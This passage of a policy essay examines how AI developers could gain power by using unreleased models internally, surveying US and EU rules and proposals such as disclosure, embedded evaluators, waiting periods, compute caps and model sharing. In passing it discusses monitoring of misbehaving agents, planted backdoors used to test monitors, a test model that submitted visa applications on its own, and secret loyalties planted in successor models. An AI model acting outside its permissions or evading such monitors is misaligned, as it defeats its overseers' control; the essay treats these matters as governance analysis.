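Outsiders would notice most easily if Marlow entered another industry. It would have to hire people, apply for licences and sell something, or go through merger review if it bought an established company. Regulators could then ask how a newcomer had become so good so quickly, which might lead them to the unreleased model.

Outsiders would see less of an AI company's trading. In the United States, large investors must report their holdings of listed shares every quarter, even if they invest only their own money, and anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must disclose the stake. Brokers and exchanges also see the orders. But none of these records shows that an unreleased model chose the trades, and the company could spread its trades over many markets and keep each position small.

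Political spending is partly visible. Super PACs, the American funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, must name their donors, but many nonprofit groups that campaign on political issues do not have to. Lobbyists report their clients, their subjects and roughly how much they earn, but not which model planned the campaign. If Marlow used a public chatbot to persuade people, auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. Auditors could test the agents officials use in a similar way, though a bias that appeared only in certain decisions would take much longer to find.

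Strategic advice and hacking wouldn't normally show up in a market. A victim might discover a break-in, and the police might trace it, but a competition authority would have no transaction to examine. The same is true of a good forecast about a rival or a well-planned approach to a senator. These are also the things Marlow could do earliest and most cheaply, before it had entered a new industry or given a regulator any reason to investigate. To find out about them, an authority would need Marlow's internal records of who had used the model and what for.

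## What existing law requires of models used internally

No law in the United States or the European Union routinely gives an authority those records. California has rules for models that developers use internally, New York has passed similar ones, and the EU's rules may apply too. The White House has also obtained voluntary promises from six companies. Most of these measures require a developer to assess how its model might cause a disaster, and some require it to report its conclusions to an official.

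### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare four American and European frameworks and find California's and New York's the most explicit about internal use. SB 53's main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must:

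- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight
- review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a frontier model "extensively internally"
- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every quarter
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and note whether internal use was involved
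- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

SB 53 sets no level of risk at which internal use must stop. The developer writes its own limits into its framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million each time it violates them. The public learns less than officials do, because a developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it makes that model available to someone outside the company.

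The revenue threshold, like the one in Senator Sanders's draft bill, exempts a company that sells nothing. Marlow could then have the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, as every frontier developer must.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with a planned start date of 1 January 2027, so developers probably had no duties under it yet in December 2026. Most of its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but Kwon and Casper find some differences:

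| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, renewed every two years |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Yes, for staff who deal with critical safety risks | None |
| Models covered | No equivalent geographic limit | Those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

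Neither law explains what "extensive" internal use means. It could depend on how many people use a model, for how long, or how much the company relies on its work. Use could also become extensive gradually, without anyone deciding that it should, so developers may have no obvious moment at which to check. Anthropic, for example, has described giving staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still in training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

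### Whether the EU AI Act covers a private model

The EU's rules could require more than California's, if they apply. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as one possible source of risk.

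They also write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office that describes how they have used the model, including to build other models, and how they plan to improve it over the next six months. Officials would learn much more about research automation from this report than from a summary of catastrophic risks.

The EU AI Act covers a company that "places on the market" a general-purpose model or "puts into service" an AI system, and it isn't clear that a developer does either when it uses a model only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, treats the question as open but finds a plausible case that the Act applies.

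Suppose a company trains a model in the United States and lets its engineers in Dublin use it. The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model plus the tools, permissions and interfaces that let it do something. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and the definition of a system doesn't depend on whether its users are customers or staff. The company therefore seems to have put a system into service. If the engineers in Dublin saw only the system's results, the Act might still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

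But the duty to assess systemic risk applies to models, and the Act covers a general-purpose model only once its developer has placed it on the market. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, Marlow has not placed anything on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

One reply is that "market" is broad enough to cover internal use. Making a model available on the market includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a company's own business is arguably a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines treat at least some models used for internal processes as placed on the market. Pistillo is unsure that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would leave very little difference between placing something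 on the market and putting it into service.

Pistillo finds a different argument more persuasive. Under recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. A model can't do much research without access to code, data and compute, so almost any useful internal model would be part of such a system.

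The same recital seems to give a developer that sells nothing a counterargument. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk, which include the largest models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, so Marlow's lawyers could still dispute the point.

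They could also rely on the Act's two research exemptions. The first covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. On Pistillo's reading, it ends when internal deployment begins. The second covers models and systems built and used only for scientific research and development. A model that also helps Marlow's lawyers and recruiters clearly has other purposes. Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify either, because the exemption is meant for work such as building models to study safety. Marlow could answer that its model only does research, and that AI research is scientific even if it eventually makes money.

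The arguments for coverage seem better overall, but they are weakest for a model that does only AI research, which is the use most likely to widen a developer's lead. A developer could also try to stay outside the Act by keeping the model and its results away from staff in the EU. It is unclear how courts would interpret the requirement that use take place in the Union, or what would count as using an output there when the output is, for example, an improved training method.

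### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps that recur across these laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. They trace the gaps to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that the risks come from customers using it.

The scope of the rules is often unclear. The federal bill, for instance, would require all developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that used a very large model only for its own research might have to take part, but a deployment ban would not affect it.

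Assessments also go out of date. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not have disclosed anything if it judged each change too small to matter. The next quarterly summary might mention the difference, but without the underlying test results.

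Quarterly summaries are slow for this purpose. Pistillo cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, so a model could be released before its first summary was due.

The third gap is that regulators may not know what to ask for or whom to ask. The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But a company could use a powerful model internally for years without officials learning of it, unless an employee told them. New York's register would help them find developers but not models. Even when developers report, neither state law gives officials an independent way to check their summaries.

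By comparison, nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies send detailed trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Equally firm rules for internal AI would be harder to write, because the same use of a model can be both a test and part of the company's normal work. A rule that covered every such use would burden a lot of harmless research.

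### What the White House Accord adds

Federal oversight has focused on models about to go on sale. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order in June set up early government access to models with strong hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary and officials cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration also decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release. These arrangements would barely affect a developer that never released its best model.

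The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, does cover internal work. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
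- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, though it mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive told reporters it was only "a start".

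In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

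An external auditor might visit once a year and read the documents the company provides, whereas Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei says the Accord advocates similar steps across the industry. That description seems generous, since much less could satisfy the Accord's third layer. An embedded evaluator would be more likely than a visiting auditor to notice that a few executives had started using a model nobody else could see, if the evaluator's access included that model.

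In October the US administration's new AI task force also told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models, which covers some internal incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this followed an incident in which an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications. Officials would learn from such reports about a model's misbehaviour, but not about obedient models that a company was using to gain an advantage.

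### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), and large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

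Congress does not appear to have passed either draft by early December. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 therefore seems to remain in force.

The effect of preemption on internal use would depend on the federal rules that came with it. California's duties on internal use would plausibly count as targeting the development of models, so the House draft could suspend them. If the federal disclosures covered internal use, the country might have one rule instead of two similar ones. If they applied only to models on sale, Congress would have removed the most explicit American rules on internal use without replacing them.

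### Preventing disasters and limiting power

Marlow could obey all these rules and still build a large private lead. It could publish a framework, assess its model, find the risk of disaster low, send its summaries on time and hire an excellent auditor. It could then use the model to speed up its research for a year.

SB 53 would not stop Marlow from using its models internally to get years ahead of Calder, because that isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Even a cyberattack that Marlow's chief executive ordered and supervised might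 fall outside this definition, although it would still be a crime under ordinary law. The RAISE Act has similar provisions, which probably have the same gaps.

The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a developer or regulator could reasonably count concentrated power as a systemic risk. But the four dangers that the Code requires every signatory to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include some ways a company might gain political influence, but using a model only to plan better than rivals would be harder to fit under any of the four. The Code also lets developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, and they are unlikely to set levels that would rule out their own success.

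The Accord's controls address dangerous capabilities and models that misbehave. Its board committee might still restrain a chief executive a little, because independent directors would hear from people other than management. But they would hear mainly about safety controls, and a secret plan to influence a regulator could pass all of those controls.

Rules meant to prevent accidents can indirectly have some effect on concentrated power. Monitoring designed to catch a misaligned model might also catch an executive misusing one that follows instructions, and an engineer who can report safety problems anonymously may report other problems too. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who deal with critical safety risks, so someone in the policy department who saw a model planning to harm a senator might not qualify.

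Supporters of these laws can reply that governments need information before they can set limits. Kwon and Casper argue that effective governance requires basic knowledge of what developers have, what it can do and how they use it. Without that knowledge, a legislature that tried to restrict research automation could easily set a limit that did nothing or one that stopped useful safety work. California's officials can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, so even confidential summaries could inform a later law.

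This is a good argument for disclosure, but to judge whether a private lead was growing, officials would need to know how far the best internal model was ahead of the public one, who could use it, and how much it was speeding up research. California's summaries are about catastrophic risk and need not contain any of this. METR learned some of it at Anthropic because the company chose to cooperate, and the company then redacted most of the best evidence.

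Still, adding questions to a report that developers already have to send should be easier than creating a new reporting system. Some of the proposed disclosure standards would do roughly that, and legal speed limits on AI research could not work without the answers.

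## Proposals to limit, open or share private use

Proposals that address private use directly range from having developers tell an official about it to forbidding parts of it. Disclosure is the least demanding, because a developer could still use its best model however it liked. But nobody could enforce the stricter rules without the same information.

### What developers would report

California's law requires quarterly summaries but lets the developer decide most of what goes in them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that the summaries could answer. The questions would cover any model a developer uses to do AI research, generate training data or run its infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the questions by selling limited access to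 a model.

The developer would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones in areas such as hacking, what share of its internal computing they use, how long they work without human steering, and roughly how many employees can use them and how senior those employees are. It would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence.

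Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures that companies should make first, because they offer a lot of benefit for little burden. These are the difference in capabilities, the model behaviours the company watches for, its safety measures, and how much of the work on its training process a human expert reviews. Someone worried about concentrated power would mostly want to know the size of the release gap and who has access. A company could make all four disclosures without revealing who can use its best model, even if only its chief executive can.

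Disclosure could also make things worse. If Calder learned that Marlow had moved a lot of compute into internal research, it might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such information only to regulators or to evaluators bound to secrecy. They also admit that outsiders can't easily verify a report, and that a company might avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose.

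Pistillo and colleagues rely more on tests. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, to write a reporting standard for the transfer of AI research to agents. Testers would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

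Companies would also measure how long they take to deal with a misbehaving agent. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. People at Anthropic review about 50 records a week. At that rate, a sudden burst of 5,000 alarms would take nearly two years to review, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

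The standard's most useful part for limiting concentrated power is a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model internally. Companies would also test whether those people reject deliberately bad proposals. But Pistillo and colleagues designed the list to keep AI from making these decisions, so a chief executive who made all of them alone would satisfy it. Requiring companies to report who makes each decision, and who else must agree, would add very little work.

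### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with an employee's access could look for what the company left out.

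Charnock and colleagues report that an outside evaluator, David Rein of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. They also report that METR has assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let it use their strongest internal models. An evaluator with that access could also measure the companies' leads over one another, if the companies agreed or the law required it.

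"Employee-like" access for evaluators might not include a model reserved for a few executives. A law could give them access to every model that anyone in the company can use, along with the records of its use. It would also have to extend their remit beyond the safety practices they would assess under Amodei's proposal, because a model that helps plan a lobbying campaign may be working safely.

Evaluators make a lead harder to hide, though they don't reduce it by themselves. They would also learn secrets worth billions of dollars to a rival or an investor, so they would need strict rules on which jobs they could take next and which shares they could own. Pistillo and colleagues think voluntary arrangements will probably not be enough in the long run, given how much Anthropic withheld from the public version of METR's assessment.

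### How a waiting period works

A waiting period would limit research automation directly. Lifland quotes a proposal by Amodei that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Research would continue with older models in the meantime.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

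A developer loses less progress than the length of the wait suggests, because its old model is still useful. Suppose Marlow's new model would make research 30% faster than the old one does. In a 14-day wait, Marlow loses about three days of progress at the new model's pace. In a 90-day wait, it loses about three weeks. It loses progress this way again with every new model, and loses more if the new model is a bigger improvement.

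The AI Futures Project has modelled these delays in more detail. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain.

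Lifland welcomes both waits but thinks even 90 days is too short. The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, resuming only if negotiations failed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

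Amodei replies that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. The disagreement is mostly about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years. If so, a delay of a few months would achieve little unless governments used it to agree on something stronger.

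### Who gains from a wait

Suppose Marlow finishes a model 90 days before Calder finishes one just as good. The effect of a wait on Marlow's head start depends on who has to observe it:

| Who waits | Marlow can use its model in research from | Calder can use its model in research from | Marlow's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Both, for 90 days | Day 90 | Day 180 | 90 days |
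| Only Marlow, for 14 days | Day 14 | Day 90 | 76 days |
| Only Marlow, for 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | None |
| Only Calder, for 14 days | Day 0 | Day 104 | 104 days |

An equal wait keeps Marlow ahead of Calder by the same number of days, but it reduces Marlow's capability lead because 90 days bring less progress when everyone's research is slower. A voluntary wait slows only the company that adopts it, so a company that is already behind falls further behind the leader. Companies therefore have a good reason to support a law while doing much less on their own.

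Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a company that has the best model and believes the industry should slow down should bar itself from using that model for frontier research. Otherwise, he says, the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. Howard made this argument in June, before Anthropic adopted its wait, and he himself opposes slowing AI down, preferring to open up the technology. The leader would lose its research advantage only while a self-imposed ban lasted, but few investors would welcome one.

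*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), distinguishes two forms of limit, a lag and a freeze. Under a lag, a developer may use only models no more capable than those it had some months ago. Under a freeze, nobody may use a model above a fixed capability level for AI research. A lag lets Marlow use a better model than Calder in research indefinitely. Under a freeze, Marlow has to stay at the permitted level and Calder can catch up to it.

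Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate those companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. This could happen if newcomers had to wait as long as the leaders, or if only large companies could afford to comply. A wait that applied only to models more capable than any on the market would slow the leaders and let the others continue.

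A US law also might not bind developers in China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to imitate and fewer good ideas to steal. Both points are fair, but a large advantage in compute doesn't help much if a few months' lead in software proves decisive.

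Amodei would also let the government block commercial releases and internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. This would avoid the problem with Representative Jayapal's framework, which could stop a developer from selling a model but not from using it. But officials could abuse the power to help a favoured company, so Amodei wants a clear administrative process. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

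These limits on research don't stop Marlow from using its new model to trade, plan or lobby during the wait. If the wait begins only when a model is "significantly" better, a developer also has an incentive to improve its models in many small steps.

### Checking how a developer uses its compute

To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to show that Marlow wasn't running the restricted model for research anywhere. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland explains that this requires two checks. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what Marlow claims, and that Marlow has no other chips. They also have to look for research done indirectly, such as with the version Marlow sells to customers or with a rival's model.

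*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the record-keeping in detail. A developer would log all its computing, including who started each job, on which model and with what data. It would then classify each job by whether it could make AI more capable and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 of the projects it had classified as unable to make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the results.

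Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat the basic version. They believe further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, OpenAI could have misreported the use of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough for a great deal of private research. They therefore want companies to publish the figures in financial disclosures or under some other rule that penalizes false statements.

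Structural separation would help here in a modest way, because auditors could compare a developer's records with its suppliers' invoices.

Once auditors can see how a developer uses its compute, a law could limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example with a slightly looser limit, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

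A cap would not change the order of the leaders either. If Marlow had 2 million chips and Calder 1 million, a 15% cap would leave them 300,000 and 150,000 for improving their models, so Marlow would still have twice as many. But the obvious way for each company to earn money from its remaining chips would be to sell access, so a cap would make the companies rely more on customers. Those customers would still not necessarily get the best model.

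elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does more of the work. Both slow the improvement of software as well as training, which Lifland thinks is important. If a rule delays only the training runs, researchers can store up improvements and use them all at once when the next run begins, and someone could steal those improvements in the meantime.

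### Sharing the best models

To understand what a developer is doing, its rivals, regulators and critics may need a model almost as good as its best one. Unlike a waiting period or a cap on private use, a duty to share access would give them one.

Governments are the obvious candidates for early access, and some agencies already have it under voluntary agreements. Governments could test the developer's claims and protect their own computers before a model with strong hacking abilities became widely available. But if only the government and the developer had the model, the government would gain the same advantage over courts, journalists and opposition parties that the developer had over everyone else. Giving access to several branches of government and some independent institutions would reduce this danger.

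Vetted outsiders can include academics, auditors and defenders of computer systems, such as the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A developer that always chose the recipients could reward its friends and exclude its critics, so it would be safer for an independent body to choose them using published criteria. A regulator could verify this kind of access quite easily by asking recipients whether their model matched the one the company's staff used.

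Giving rivals access to a leading developer's models would reduce its lead most directly. It would also help them train competing models on the leader's answers. A developer that had to share each model immediately would have less reason to pay for the next one, though a delay before sharing or a reasonable fee would preserve some of that incentive.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants everyone to have access to these models. Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but would also bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. If developers still took two to six months to prepare a model for release, they would wait about five to nine months before using it in research. They would also have a strong reason to release it sooner, whether or not it was ready.

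Patel expects the release gap to grow unless a law prevents it. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks that AI research doesn't require, such as designing slides. This work slows the company's own research. As models replace more office workers, releases may also make the public and politicians angrier, while internal progress attracts less attention.

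Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such a model is even more dangerous to put in charge of building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, they may not catch agents corrupting the training data of the next model. Patel would also count releasing a version with safeguards as releasing the model, so Anthropic could have used Mythos in research once Claude Fable had been on sale for long enough.

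This argument is good but incomplete, because public release adds other dangers. Millions of strangers, some malicious, can spend months looking for a way around a public model's safeguards, whereas a company can choose who uses a model internally and watch them closely. A model that never tries to deceive its developer could still give a terrorist useful instructions. A company might therefore be right to keep a model private for a while even if it trusted the model completely.

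Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to overtake American companies. But then Calder couldn't use them for that research either, and Marlow would keep its research advantage after the 90 days. The rule would still allow more public scrutiny and give the public better products, but it might do little to reduce Marlow's lead. If released models did do this research, Calder could use Marlow's model for it while Marlow had to wait, unless the wait applied to other companies' models too.

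A law could instead cap the release gap directly. A cap in months would be simple, but it would weaken as research sped up, because each month would bring more progress. A cap on the difference in capability would hold up better, but evaluators would have to test internal and public models regularly and agree on which abilities counted.

Choosing which abilities a cap covers could also ease the conflict between sharing and safety. A cap could apply to coding, forecasting, legal analysis and scientific reasoning, which help people compete with a developer and hold it to account, but exclude detailed help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Vetted defenders could get some of the excluded abilities earlier. The division can't be perfect, since a model that is very good at finding bugs is also good at finding ways to break in. But for ordinary office and research work, the case for sharing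 seems stronger than the case against it if the safeguards are reasonably good.

### Rules for a company's own staff

A company could also keep its best model private but restrict what its own people may do with it. It might adopt such rules voluntarily, or a law might require them.

Logged use is the easiest to arrange. The records that Dean and Larsen propose would identify who sent each internal request and usually include a transcript. They want the records to measure research, but the records would also show whether a policy team had used an unreleased model to study a senator. Dean and Larsen make an exception for transcripts that a company has agreed not to keep. That may be sensible for customers with confidential data, but if executives could use the exception too, it would cover the conversations an investigator would most want to read.

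A rule could require several people to approve sensitive uses, as banks do for large payments. Nobody could approve every request from 30,000 agents, so the list of sensitive uses would have to be short. It might include switching off a monitoring system, changing how a model treats particular people, searching another organisation's systems for flaws, and planning a campaign against a named official. At least one approver should not owe their job to the chief executive, perhaps an independent director or an embedded evaluator.

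Charnock and colleagues give examples of prohibited uses, such as letting a model change its own weights or see customers' data unsupervised. Such rules restrict what a model may do but not what an executive may ask of it, so a company could prohibit many uses and still let its leaders use the model to plan whatever they liked.

Developers can also train models to refuse illegitimate orders, such as one to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups gives a good reason to do this, since obedient AI would otherwise replace employees who might have refused. The versions that executives use would have to refuse too, and a "helpful-only" model, if the company keeps one, never does. An executive could also get around these refusals by ordering someone to retrain the model, or by splitting a plan into requests that each look innocent.

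These refusals should be narrow. A model that resisted every order it disliked would be harder for its developer to correct, and its judgement might be wrong. It would be safer for the model to decline openly and alert someone outside the chain of command than to sabotage the task or intervene on its own.

Internal rules would hardly change Marlow's lead over Calder, and Marlow could still use the model to plan ordinary ways to beat Calder in the market. The rules are valuable because they bring back people who can object. An evaluator could inspect the logs, send forbidden requests to see whether anyone stopped them, and check that no unlogged copy of the model was running.

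### A Volcker rule for AI developers

Structural separation in its usual form does not cover private use, but legislators could extend it to do so. The best-known precedent is the Volcker rule, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. It bars banks and their affiliates from short-term trading for their own profit, and mostly from owning hedge funds. Banks may still trade for their clients, hold securities that clients are likely to want, and protect themselves against losses.

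A bank that buys bonds on Monday and sells them on Wednesday might be serving a client or making a bet, and the trades can look identical. Regulators took more than three years to write detailed rules for the ban on banks trading for themselves. They initially presumed that a bank was doing so if it held a position for less than 60 days, but dropped that presumption in 2019. The ban still led large banks to close their dedicated trading desks, so a rule can affect the most obvious cases even when its boundaries are unclear.

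A similar rule for AI would let Marlow build models for customers but not use them for its own purposes. The rule would be fairly clear for financial trading. Marlow could not run a trading desk or own a hedge fund, and regulators already know how to look for both. It would be much harder to apply to politics, because a company may lawfully petition the government, and a ban on using a particular tool to plan its lobbying would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

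Research would be the hardest activity to define. Amodei describes a spectrum from using AI to speed up arithmetic on chips and filter training data, which companies have done for years, to models building their own successors without human involvement. Testing a new model also means using it, and the results may show how to make a better one. Dean and Larsen need only separate research that improves capabilities from other work, but even they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

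A complete ban on using AI in research would cut researchers' current output by 60% if Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold productivity gain is about right, or by 90% if Cotra's tenfold estimate is. Safety researchers would also lose their best tools unless the law exempted them. An exemption would give developers a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research, since better methods for controlling a model's behaviour often make the model more useful. Developers in other countries would keep using AI in their research.

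If a ban covered only a developer's own models, Marlow could still buy Calder's, and Calder could buy Marlow's. That might be an improvement, since each would have a reason to want the other to sell a good model. A simpler rule would let developers use any model in research as long as outsiders could buy it on the same terms. This is close to Patel's proposal, and officials wouldn't have to decide whether every piece of code was part of AI research. They would need to know only which models the researchers used, though a developer could still cheat by selling a worse version under the same name.

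The US government's 1956 settlement with the telephone company AT&T is a precedent for sharing. The government had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. Under the settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, mostly without royalties, and its future ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay almost entirely within the regulated telephone business. Other companies could therefore use inventions from AT&T's laboratories, including the transistor, in industries that AT&T could not enter.

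The equivalent for Marlow would be a duty to license its methods or sell access to its best model, combined with a ban on entering its customers' industries. But patents are already public, while most of Marlow's methods are secret, so the law would have to make Marlow reveal them, perhaps to foreign rivals as well. Wider access would also create a security risk that patent licences do not, because some people could use a sufficiently capable model to break into a bank's computer systems.

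The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the AT&T settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, AT&T could still shut competitors out, and the free licences had no measurable effect. Similarly, licences from Marlow might help drug and software companies a lot but help Calder much less, if Marlow still had more compute and could use each new model months before Calder did.
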